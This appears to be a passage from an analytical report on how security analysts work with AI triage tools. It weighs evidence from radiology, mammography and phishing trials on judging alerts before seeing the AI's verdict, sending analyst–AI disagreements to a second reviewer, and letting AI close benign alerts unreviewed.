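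When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the judge-first group. The researchers also compared accuracy on the types of finding on which radiologists tend to agree, where the right answer is therefore most certain. When the AI was wrong, the judge-first group was right 66% of the time and the other group 62%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few radiologists. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Over all findings, the judge-first group was 90% accurate and the other group 91%, while the AI alone reached 94%. The judge-first group missed 17% of the findings that were present and the other group 16%, so judging first did not reduce misses, the error that matters most in a SOC.

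The order made little difference for findings that need immediate care. The two groups accepted 67% and 65% of the AI's flags on those findings, compared with 76% and 65% on less serious ones. Perhaps the radiologists examined the dangerous findings closely regardless of the order. That offers limited reassurance for alert triage, because an attack the AI mistakes for routine activity may also look routine to the analyst.

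*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) measured people's judgements before and after they saw bad advice. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave an assessment that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

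On that third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. This large difference shows how much harm a wrong assessment does, but not whether judging first prevents it. When the judge-first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment, the share who were right fell to 43%. The other group scored 34% at the same step, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

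Few people adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 people in the judge-first group, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment and 32 afterwards. The published counts imply that 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and the remaining 32 settled on "medium". In triage, a similar loss of confidence might lead an analyst to escalate an alert, which is much better than closing it. Analysts could not express that doubt on a screen that offers only "malicious" and "benign".

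The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI's assessment was wrong in three of them. After seeing the assessments, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the other group were right on all three. In the judge-first group, 21% accepted at least one of the wrong assessments, compared with 24% in the other group. The AI's mistakes therefore affected both groups almost equally, although people had judged the cases better before seeing the assessments.

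### Do people cling to their first answer?

Critics of the design can cite how little the radiologists who judged first used the AI's assessment. After seeing it, they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. When it differed from their own answer, they adopted it about 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They also spent little time on it and found it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for radiologists who saw it from the start. When they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group.

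Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people prefer not to reopen a completed analysis because doing so takes mental effort. If so, analysts who judge an alert first may just anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's.

Whether this harms overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let w be the share of the AI's verdicts that are wrong, g the gain in people's accuracy on those cases, and l the loss in their accuracy on the others. Judging first raises overall accuracy only if w × g is greater than (1 − w) × l, or

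w > l / (g + l).

In the experiment with meals, g was 19 percentage points and l was about 5, so the AI had to be wrong more than 21% of the time for judging first to improve accuracy. It was wrong 25% of the time, and accuracy barely rose. For the radiologists, g was 4 points and l was 2, which puts the threshold at about 33%, and their AI was wrong on about 6% of findings. These estimates are rough, but an AI that is wrong on 22 of every 1,000 alerts (2.2%) is far below both thresholds. In a SOC with an AI that accurate, judging first would probably lower the share of alerts analysts get right.

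Defenders of judging first can reply that this share is a poor measure for a SOC, since a missed attack costs much more than a false alarm. Suppose that analysts who judge first catch 19 more of every 100 attacks that the AI wrongly calls benign, but also escalate 5 more of every 100 harmless alerts that it correctly clears. If 5% of the "benign" verdicts are wrong, as in Microsoft's trial, judging first is worthwhile once a miss costs more than 5 times as much as a false alarm. If only one "benign" verdict in 970 is wrong, a miss must cost about 255 times as much. At 15 minutes per false alarm, that is around 64 hours of analysts' time. A serious intrusion can easily cost more, but many malicious alerts concern attacks that have already failed. People choosing ingredients may behave differently from analysts, so the example mainly shows how strongly the case for judging first depends on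 how often the AI's "benign" verdicts are wrong.

Analysts who never changed their first verdict would perform like the phishing trial's Control arm, which caught about as many attacks as the arm with AI but raised more than twice as many false alarms. Judging first is therefore only worthwhile if analysts change their minds when the AI has found something they missed.

In the criminal cases, participants gave up correct answers too readily, but *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) found that doctors made useful revisions. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Forty-three gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other 27 saw the AI's first. Both groups then received a comparison that listed agreements and disagreements and criticised each proposed diagnosis.

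The judge-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These physicians were willing to revise their answers, possibly because the comparison gave them reasons, whereas the radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure of that explanation.

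The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first still did slightly better overall, at 85%, but the difference could be due to chance. They scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. Everett and colleagues did not separate the cases in which the AI was wrong. The AI alone scored 87%, and when an adviser is that good, giving it more influence will usually improve scores. The trial is good evidence that people who judge first can still learn from an AI, but it can't show whether judging first protects them from its errors.

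It also found that the AI tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses when it had seen them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, but in only 3% where it had worked independently. An assistant that reads an analyst's note saying "looks benign" could likewise repeat that view, and the analyst might mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The AI should therefore reach its verdict without access to the analyst's. An agent that investigates each alert automatically, before anyone opens it, can do this.

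Persistent disagreements can also be useful because a SOC can send them to another reviewer. Agudo and colleagues recommend involving a third party after finding that final judgments were not good despite good first judgments.

### Written reasons and longer AI output

The experiments that compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer mostly used short verdicts. SOC assistants write explanations, investigation plans and draft reports, and recent studies of cognitive forcing with this kind of output have had mixed results.

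Requiring a written reason, the last step of the judge-first procedure, may not help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices. They followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without any protection, and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the right moment. When they also had to write a response to the warning, there was no detectable benefit over having no protection. Each version had only 30 participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and nobody had to commit to an answer before seeing the chatbot's. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that requiring people to write more makes them think more.

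The question an analyst answers may matter more than how much they write. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept the resulting draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed, but this worked less well, and combining the two prompts brought no further improvement. A triage screen could have analysts state what must be true for the AI's verdict to be right. For the Companion's infostealer report, the answer would have been that the malware was on the machine, which the analyst could then have checked.

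People who first judge correctly can also add the AI's errors to their final text. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote answers to personnel questions from a reference document, with help from a language model whose output sometimes included invented content. In one of three forcing designs, people wrote their own answer before they saw the model's. The forcing designs improved the quality of the answers overall, but didn't significantly reduce the harm from invented content. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even where the two conflicted. An analyst could similarly record the right verdict and then file an AI-written report that contradicts it.

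People who judge first can still over-rely on AI advice when several AIs agree. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted incomes, criminal reoffending or the outcome of speed dates. They each made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final decision. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People over-relied on the advice when the AIs largely agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. In a SOC, several agents may examine the same alert using the same logs, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it appears.

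### Changed judgments in simulated triage

Rajhans's study comes closer to addressing this question than any other security research. Its software logged each time one of the 24 participants changed an initial judgment of an alert after reading the AI's explanation. The share of alerts on which they did so ranged from 12%, when they saw only the AI's confidence, to 23%, when they could also open a written rationale. That is roughly 12 to 22 changes out of 96 alerts for each type of explanation.

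These numbers are weak evidence about judging first, because the study compares ways of explaining a recommendation and every participant worked with the same order of events. The paper also doesn't describe requiring participants to commit to a judgment before the AI's recommendation appeared, so their "initial" judgments may already have reflected it. Rajhans calls the changes behind the 23% figure justified but doesn't report how many corrected an error and how many introduced one. Participants averaged 17 to 21 seconds per alert, while a real investigation takes 10 to 20 minutes.

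### Shadow mode

Security teams use a form of independent judgment when they introduce an AI in shadow mode. The system records the AI's verdicts, but nobody acts on them. Analysts handle the same alerts as usual, and the team compares the two sets of verdicts. This resembles judging first, except that analysts aren't shown the AI's verdict afterward. Shadow mode protects them from anchoring while it lasts, but its purpose is to test the AI.

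Swimlane, a security automation vendor, recommends in *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* that the AI and the analyst judge each case independently. The team then calculates how often they agree on each type of case. Types with at least 98% agreement become candidates for automatic closure. At 90% agreement, the analyst sees the AI's verdict and can confirm it with one click. Analysts fully investigate types with too little data and cases where the AI reports low confidence. Swimlane says it benchmarked its own AI agents against about 35,000 human investigations.

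The comparison is large, but the account doesn't give the overall rate of agreement, the mix of cases or the number of real attacks among them. It is also unclear whether analysts handled those investigations alongside the AI or had completed them earlier. Most importantly, agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because an attack that both the AI and the analyst miss counts as a success. If 1% of alerts were real attacks, an AI that called every alert benign would agree with a faultless analyst 99% of the time, which passes the 98% threshold.

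The comparison doesn't measure overreliance either, because analysts did not see the AI's verdicts. Their behaviour may change once the trial ends and they start using the one-click screen, which, unlike the judge-first design, shows the AI's verdict before the analyst judges the alert. Swimlane recommends this screen for types of case where the AI and the analysts had disagreed one time in ten.

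Shadow mode can still give a SOC a record of how its analysts judge alerts without AI, which most SOCs lack. At the university, the analysts agreed with all of the Companion's "benign" verdicts. A few weeks of independent verdicts on similar alerts would have given the researchers a baseline for judging that agreement.

### A trial period or a permanent rule

During a rollout, the team collects independent verdicts mainly to measure how often the AI and the analysts are wrong. It needs them for a limited time and can accept some extra work. A permanent judge-first rule has to prevent mistakes on every shift, including when the queue is long and analysts have used the AI for years. No experiment described here followed people for nearly that long.

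Reliance can change a great deal over such a period. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI deserved more trust, or they may have become less careful, and the falling rate alone doesn't show which. Either way, a SOC that measures its analysts' reliance in the first month can't assume the result will hold a year later. Updates to the AI can also make the measurements obsolete.

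Analysts may also come to resent the extra step. Among the veterinary radiologists, the two groups differed in how often they found the AI useful by less than 10 percentage points for the first five images and by as much as 30 for the last five. The gap grew within 40 images, and an analyst could handle 40 alerts in a few days. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both orders. The physicians averaged 57 seconds more per case when they judged first, a difference that could be chance but, if real, would add up across a SOC.

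If analysts must always judge an alert before seeing the AI's verdict, their first verdict could also become a formality. Most alerts are harmless, so an analyst could enter "benign" every time, read the AI's verdict and only then decide. The records would wrongly suggest that the analyst had assessed each alert independently. Warning signs would include first verdicts that are entered very quickly or are almost always "benign".

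A SOC could limit these problems by requiring a first judgment on only some alerts. Fogliato and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence to decide, case by case, whether the person judges before seeing its verdict. That would direct effort to alerts where the AI is uncertain, but analysts would still see its verdict first when it is confident and wrong. A random selection would include some of these mistakes. It would also continue to provide unaided verdicts after the rollout, which the team could use to check whether analysts had begun to follow the AI more closely.

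## What is gained by sending disagreements between analyst and AI to a second reviewer?

Sending disagreements to a second reviewer can catch attacks that the AI missed, but only if the analyst noticed them, and most of the alerts the reviewer sees will be harmless. Rates from Microsoft's phishing trial imply that this would catch about one missed attack for every 17 disagreements when analysts judge without seeing the AI's verdict. The best evidence on how reviewers handle such cases comes from breast screening, where two people usually read each mammogram and several recent studies have added AI as a reader.

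### From two verdicts to a review queue

In disagreement routing, the analyst and the AI each record a verdict on the same alert, and software compares them. The SOC closes the alert if both verdicts are "benign" and investigates it if both are "malicious". If the verdicts differ, the alert goes to a separate queue, where a second reviewer, usually someone more senior, examines the evidence and decides. In the university's case, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign", so a reviewer would have had to confirm that the infostealer was not on the machine before anyone closed the ticket.

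The SOC also has to define what counts as a disagreement. If the firewall has already blocked an attack, "malicious" and "benign" verdicts may lead to the same action, so a rule that compares actions ("close" or "pass on") rather than verdicts could keep such alerts out of the second reviewer's queue.

Screening programmes differ in whether readers can see each other's decisions. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's decision, and the most experienced reader settled disagreements with access to both decisions. At the sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the second reader could look up the first reader's opinion, which makes the two opinions less independent.

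A second reviewer may correct more errors when they know which verdict came from the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women that already carried a first reader's marks. For half the cases, the radiologists knew whether an AI or a colleague had made the marks. They corrected the first reader's errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they did not. The radiologists had also read a summary of the AI's common mistakes, so a reviewer without one might benefit less. They reviewed every case, whereas a reviewer in a SOC would see only disagreements.

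### Errors that never reach the reviewer

An attack that both the analyst and the AI call benign produces no disagreement. The share of the AI's misses that reach the reviewer is therefore

1 − P(analyst says "benign" | AI wrongly says "benign").

That probability rises if the analyst sees the AI's verdict and follows it, which a judge-first design is meant to prevent. It also rises if the same evidence misleads both of them. When Tsegai and colleagues tested AI agents on simulated alerts, one agent dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its log searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An analyst who judges first but searches the same incomplete logs could still reach the same wrong conclusion as the AI.

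Sossavi and colleagues' results show that a second reader can miss many of the first reader's errors. In 52 readings where the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20. The second readers may have relied too much on the first reader's marks, or the cancers may have been hard to see.

### Disagreements in 1,000 emails

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious. The AI flags 96 of the malicious emails (80%), misses 24, and raises no false alarms. The table uses the rates Bono measured for analysts with and without AI verdicts.

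| | Analyst judges independently | Analyst sees the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the AI caught, analyst says "benign" | 17 | 12 |
| Harmless email the AI cleared, analyst says "malicious" | 308 | 123 |
| Attack the AI missed, analyst says "malicious" | 20 | 13 |
| **Total disagreements** | **345** | **148** |
| Attacks that both call benign | 4 | 11 |

When analysts see the AI's verdict, the second reviewer's queue is less than half as long, and one disagreement in 11 leads to a rescue instead of one in 17. But the queue is shorter partly because analysts have accepted the AI's mistakes, and the number of attacks that nobody catches rises from 4 to 11. If analysts judge independently, there are about 197 more reviews and 7 more attacks are rescued, or roughly 28 extra reviews per additional rescue. Analysts in the trial took about two minutes per email, so at that pace each additional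 rescue would take a reviewer about an hour.

The gain from a second reviewer depends on whose verdict would otherwise stand. If it would have been the AI's, the reviewer can catch the 20 attacks that the AI missed and the analyst flagged. If it would have been the analyst's first verdict, the reviewer can catch the 17 attacks that the analyst cleared and the AI flagged. But an analyst who sees a conflicting AI verdict may abandon a correct answer, as people did in Agudo and colleagues' study of criminal cases. When the disagreement goes to a second reviewer, the analyst no longer has to decide whether to switch.

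Real AI misses may be harder for people to catch than the planted ones, which the agent had recognised as attacks. If analysts noticed only half of the AI's 24 misses, there would be 12 rescues instead of 20, but the queue would shrink only from 345 to 337.

The size of the queue is also uncertain, because most of the disagreements in it are analysts' false alarms, which the trial's pay scheme may have encouraged. At the university, analysts who had seen the Companion's output disagreed with it on only 7 of 108 tickets. A SOC could measure its own disagreement rate in shadow mode before assigning anyone to the queue.

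### What double reading has found

Disagreements between two people reading the same mammogram give a baseline for those between analyst and AI. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed two years of disagreements at one screening unit. Of 815 women whose cases went to a consensus meeting, 312 had to return for further tests and 40 had cancer, about one in 20. In Batohi, Rahim and colleagues' *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (2013), readers had disagreed on 57 of the 670 cancers that screening found. Both readers had therefore noticed most of the cancers found, and neither count includes cancers that both missed.

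Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing one of the two readers with AI. They used past mammograms from two London screening centres and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the cases that needed arbitration. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but they estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% because the AI did half of the ordinary readings. That estimate assumes that arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, which matches the timings in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (132 seconds for arbitration and 25 for a single reading).

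The reviewers removed most of the AI's false alarms but also some of its best findings. They correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, and wrongly overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. Most of those 93 cancers were diagnosed only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. Before arbitration, the workflow with AI had flagged about a third of such later-diagnosed cancers, more than twice the share that two human readers flagged. After arbitration, that share fell to about 8%, compared with about 6% for the human workflow, and the two workflows were about equally accurate overall.

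Some of the overruled findings were hard to accept on the evidence shown, because the AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose tumour location was on record. A reviewer in a SOC could face a similar problem if the AI reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as by flagging a harmless process on a machine that an attacker does control.

Reviewers may also hold the AI's findings to a stricter standard than a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of almost 55,000 women. A panel of radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of the AI's group had cancer, compared with 3.4% of the radiologist's group. For every 1,000 cases discussed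 from each group, the panel therefore found about 10 cancers in the AI's group and 5 in the radiologist's, despite recalling about a third as many women from the AI's group.

These rates suggest, but don't prove, that the panel dismissed some cancers that only the AI had flagged. The signs may have been less obvious in the AI's cases, and the trial had not yet followed up the women who were not recalled. Sossavi and colleagues found that knowing the source helped reviewers correct errors, mainly the AI's false alarms. But scepticism about the AI could also lead a security reviewer to dismiss a correct warning.

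### How many extra reviews does each cancer take?

When AI is an additional reader, researchers can count the extra reviews it causes. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to the usual two radiologists, who did not see its output until the consensus meeting. The number of cases at the meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264. Screening found 10 more cancers, or one for every 86 extra reviews. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of a particularly aggressive type, so it could not safely have replaced both of them.

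In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), De Vries, Lip and colleagues arranged another review only when the AI flagged a woman who had not been recalled after ordinary double reading. Among 10,889 women, this led to 1,345 extra reviews and 55 recalls. It found 11 cancers, one for every 122 extra reviews, in addition to the 106 found by ordinary screening. Most of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds, so finding the extra cancers took relatively little time.

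A stricter threshold for flagging disagreements makes each review far more likely to find something. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines a "safety net" used in Germany, which alerts radiologists when they have judged a mammogram normal but the AI considers it highly suspicious, and requires them to reconsider. The alert appeared 2,233 times, radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer, about one for every 11 alerts. Some of these cancers would have been found anyway, because another radiologist also read each mammogram. The safety net needs no second reviewer because it asks the same person to look again, but it relies on that person being willing to change their mind.

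A randomised trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared AI-supported mammography screening as a whole with standard double reading. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI workflow was at least not meaningfully worse. But the AI output also determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and was available to them as advice while they read, so the result can't show how much arbitration contributed.

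### What carries over to security

The basic trade-off should hold in a SOC, though the screening numbers transfer much less well. Two readers who make different mistakes catch more together than either does alone, but their disagreements create extra work, and whoever settles them will sometimes reject the correct verdict.

Real attacks can be far rarer than the cancers found in screening. Screening finds roughly 7 to 10 cancers per 1,000 women, while Yang and colleagues linked only one network alert in 10,000 to a successful attack. Attacks were more common in the phishing example, at 120 per 1,000 emails. If only 1% of those emails were malicious and the other rates stayed the same, there would still be about 350 disagreements but fewer than two rescues. A reviewer who saw one real rescue in 200 cases might start closing the rest by habit, which would bring overreliance into the second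 review as well.

Unlike a tumour on a medical scan, an attacker can deliberately try to fool both the AI and the analyst. An attacker can test an email against common AI tools and write it to resemble ordinary business correspondence, which raises the chance that both make the same mistake. An attacker could also send many ambiguous messages to fill the review queue before a more serious attempt.

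Time also matters more in security. A woman can wait a few days for a consensus meeting, but the intruder at the supercomputing centre was downloading files within two minutes. A SOC therefore needs to decide what to do about an alert while the second review is pending. It could restrict the affected account or machine until the reviewer decides, but only 37 of the 345 disagreements were attacks, so most of those restrictions would interrupt legitimate work.

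Screening programmes eventually learn from biopsies and later cancers which decisions were wrong. Warren and colleagues could identify the 93 mistaken overrulings only because they had more than three years of follow-up. A SOC may never find out that its reviewer wrongly closed an alert.

### Making it harder to close than to escalate

Without a reviewer, a SOC can escalate every alert that either the analyst or the AI flags. In the phishing example with independent verdicts, this would send 424 of the 1,000 emails to a full investigation and miss only the four attacks that both called benign. A reviewer could filter out many of the 308 false alarms before the full investigation, but might wrongly close some of the real attacks.

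Security staff seem increasingly worried about the kind of error this rule guards against. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They described a shift in concern from false alarms, the traditional burden of SOC work, to attacks missed through over-reliance on language models. The interviews don't show how often such attacks are missed.

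The two kinds of disagreement lead to very different proportions of real attacks among the alerts reviewed. When the AI labels an alert "malicious" and the analyst labels it "benign", the example produces 17 reviews, all of real attacks because this AI raises no false alarms. The opposite disagreement produces 328 reviews and 20 attacks. A SOC with little reviewing time might check only the first kind, as the German safety net does. That would catch analysts' mistakes with few reviews, but it would not catch attacks the AI has missed. For those, the SOC would have to keep the alert open on the analyst's "malicious" verdict alone.

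The reviewer can also require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. In a system that Tsegai and colleagues built, the deciding agent escalates an alert on concrete signs of an attack. To close one, it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it. An empty search result isn't enough. Human reviewers could follow the same rule, although proving that activity is harmless usually takes longer than finding a reason for suspicion.

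### A second AI as the other reader

Replacing the analyst with another AI would make double reading much cheaper. A SOC could run two models on every alert and send only their disagreements to a person. This works poorly if the models make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such shared errors on a task outside security, choosing the better of two AI-written responses. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two models that are each wrong with probability p and whose errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

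p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model's error rate (p) is 8% and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.56, the first model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and the second shares about 48 of them. Disagreements would expose only the other 32. If the errors were independent, the models would share about 6, and disagreements would expose about 74.

Buying the second model from another company may not prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between those from the same company, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlations between models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation (0.07)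 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so pairing them with a leading model would send roughly a third of all cases to the review queue.

Sending a disagreement to a person is safer than letting the models vote on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a person who reviews the disagreements has a chance to find correct answers that were outvoted.

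The most relevant security evidence comes from Tsegai and colleagues, who tested five agents on a simulated company network. When an agent reviewed its own decision, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Combining the agents worked better: at least one of the five escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, while the best single agent escalated about 134. Letting any one of them escalate would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts out of 1,022. All five agents missed the remaining 26 attacks, so comparing their decisions would not have sent those to a person.

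AIDA divides the work between agents that run on the same model. One group investigates and commits to a verdict. Another agent challenges the verdict using the evidence but without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a separate judge decides or asks for more evidence. In its developers' tests, AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best of five earlier agents. The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts without overturning a correct one, which suggests that a reviewer with a fresh context can help even when it runs on the same model.

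The test was easier than it sounds, though. Two detection rules, both for failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. The agents didn't know this pattern, but AIDA's result is still weak evidence about attacks that resemble normal activity.

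### Using resolved disagreements to improve the AI

Each resolved disagreement gives the SOC a labelled example. If the reviewer also records a reason, the team can tell whether to change the AI, retrain an analyst, or clarify a policy. In De Vries and colleagues' mammography study, reviewers gave "no notable change since the last mammogram" as the reason for 53.6% of the cases they did not recall. A SOC whose reviewers often write "known backup job" could give the AI access to the backup schedule.

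The team can also adjust the AI's threshold. Lehnen and colleagues noticed that no cancers were found among certain low-scoring calcium deposits that the AI flagged. They calculated that no longer flagging these deposits, and flagging some suspicious masses just below the threshold instead, would have raised the AI's recall from 88.7% to 93.0% but increased the number of flagged cases from 1,223 to 1,759. They chose this change after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new patients.

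Swimlane recommends feeding analysts' overrides back into its agents, along with auto-closed cases that someone later reopens. It doesn't report how often the overrides were right or how much the agents improved. An override doesn't always mean the AI was wrong. Only one of the university's seven contradictory tickets was a clear AI error. Treating all seven as AI mistakes would have trained the Companion to copy the analysts' preferences, including any bad ones.

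Reviewers' decisions can also be wrong. If the London centres had used arbitration results to retrain their AI straight away, the 93 cancers would have been labelled false alarms, and the AI would have learned to ignore some of the early signs that only it had detected. A SOC can reduce this risk by keeping doubtful cases out of the training data and correcting old labels when a later incident reveals a mistake. It also shouldn't estimate the AI's error rate from disagreements alone, because they exclude attacks that both the AI and the analyst missed.

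## Which alerts can the AI close without a person looking?

An AI can reasonably close alerts without a person looking when finding the few attacks it misses would cost more than the attacks would. For reported phishing emails, this depends mainly on the share of attacks the AI misses. If it catches 80% of them, an analyst who reads the emails it cleared finds a missed attack about every two hours, which is usually worth the time. If it catches 95%, finding each missed attack takes about eight hours.

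### The case for closing and the case against

Microsoft's agent already closes the emails it judges harmless, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign protocol". Analysts in the trial usually agreed with the agent's "benign" verdicts, including many of the wrong ones, so Bono argues that having analysts read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. The time saved shrinks as attacks become more common, because there are fewer harmless emails to skip. If 30% of emails were malicious, analysts would find attacks 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast with the agent, compared with 6.5 times in the headline result.

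Swimlane also argues that analysts often close a ticket with a one-line note, while its agent records the evidence, precedents and reasoning behind each verdict. This record helps an auditor reconstruct a decision, but it can help stop an attack only if someone reads it in time.

The argument for having a person look is that a missed attack is the most damaging error in triage, and analysts who look still catch some of them. Analysts in the trial caught 54% of the attacks even when the screen showed a wrong "benign" verdict. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) cites the breach of the phone-software company 3CX as a reason to demand stronger evidence before AI agents close alerts.

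Bono's argument also has two weaknesses. First, analysts who never saw the agent's verdicts caught 83% of the same attacks, so review by analysts who do see the verdicts may add little partly because the verdicts influence their conclusions. Second, Bono concludes that the policy has "no protection costs" because the difference in recall was not statistically significant. With an agent that is 80% accurate, the estimated loss was four percentage points, which is outside the three-point band Bono had given as an example of acceptable change. The trial was too small to show whether the true loss is zero or larger than four points.

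### A thousand emails under two policies

In the earlier example, 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious. The AI flags 96 of the attacks, misses 24 and raises no false alarms. If it closes everything it judges benign, analysts read only the 96 flagged emails. At the trial's rates they confirm 88% of those, so the SOC catches about 84 attacks in 4.5 hours of work.

If analysts instead read all 1,000 emails with the verdicts visible, they also catch about 13 (54%) of the 24 attacks the AI missed. Reading the other 904 emails takes 27 hours at 1.8 minutes each.

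| | AI catches 80% of attacks | AI catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the AI misses | 24 | 6 |
| Attacks caught if the AI closes benign verdicts unseen | 84 | 100 |
| Extra attacks caught if analysts read everything | 13 | 3 |
| Extra reading time | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Reading time per extra attack | 2 hours | 8 hours |

The 80% column is probably closer to how the product performed at the time. The agent judged all 93 emails in Bono's original sample correctly, but Bono writes that 80% precision and recall are close to what Microsoft measured internally on large random samples.

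Analysts who read every email also mistake about 14% of the 880 harmless ones for attacks, which creates 123 false alarms. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, that adds 31 hours to the reading time, and the total time per extra attack caught rises to about 4.5 hours with the weaker AI and 18 hours with the stronger one. Hiding the AI's verdicts from analysts would catch a few more attacks but create many more false alarms.

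The same calculation works for other kinds of alert. Leaving false alarms aside, the reading time per extra attack is

t / (m × c),

where t is the time needed to review one alert, m is the share of the AI's "benign" verdicts that are wrong, and c is the chance that an analyst who looks will notice the mistake. Closing alerts unseen makes sense if a missed attack costs less than this. For an AI that is wrong on one "benign" verdict in 970, with reviews that take 15 minutes and the same 54% chance of noticing, each extra attack would take about 450 hours to find. Few SOCs could justify that, so the policy is much easier to defend for slow investigations with rare attacks than for phishing emails. But this holds only if the AI's misses really are that rare, which the SOC can't know without checking a sample of what the AI has closed.

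### Reviewing the alerts the AI flags

Under both policies, analysts check the emails that the AI flags. At the trial's rates, the analysts wrongly clear about 12 of the 96 attacks in those emails. Checking flagged alerts can only lose attacks that the AI has already found. To catch attacks that the AI missed, analysts have to check the alerts it cleared, and they can't lose any attacks by doing so.

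*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulated this loss. In the model, detection tools that use AI raise alerts, analysts review some of them, and the system acts on the rest automatically. Raising the reviewed share from 12% to 100% cut the rate of false alarms that led to action from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowered the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%.

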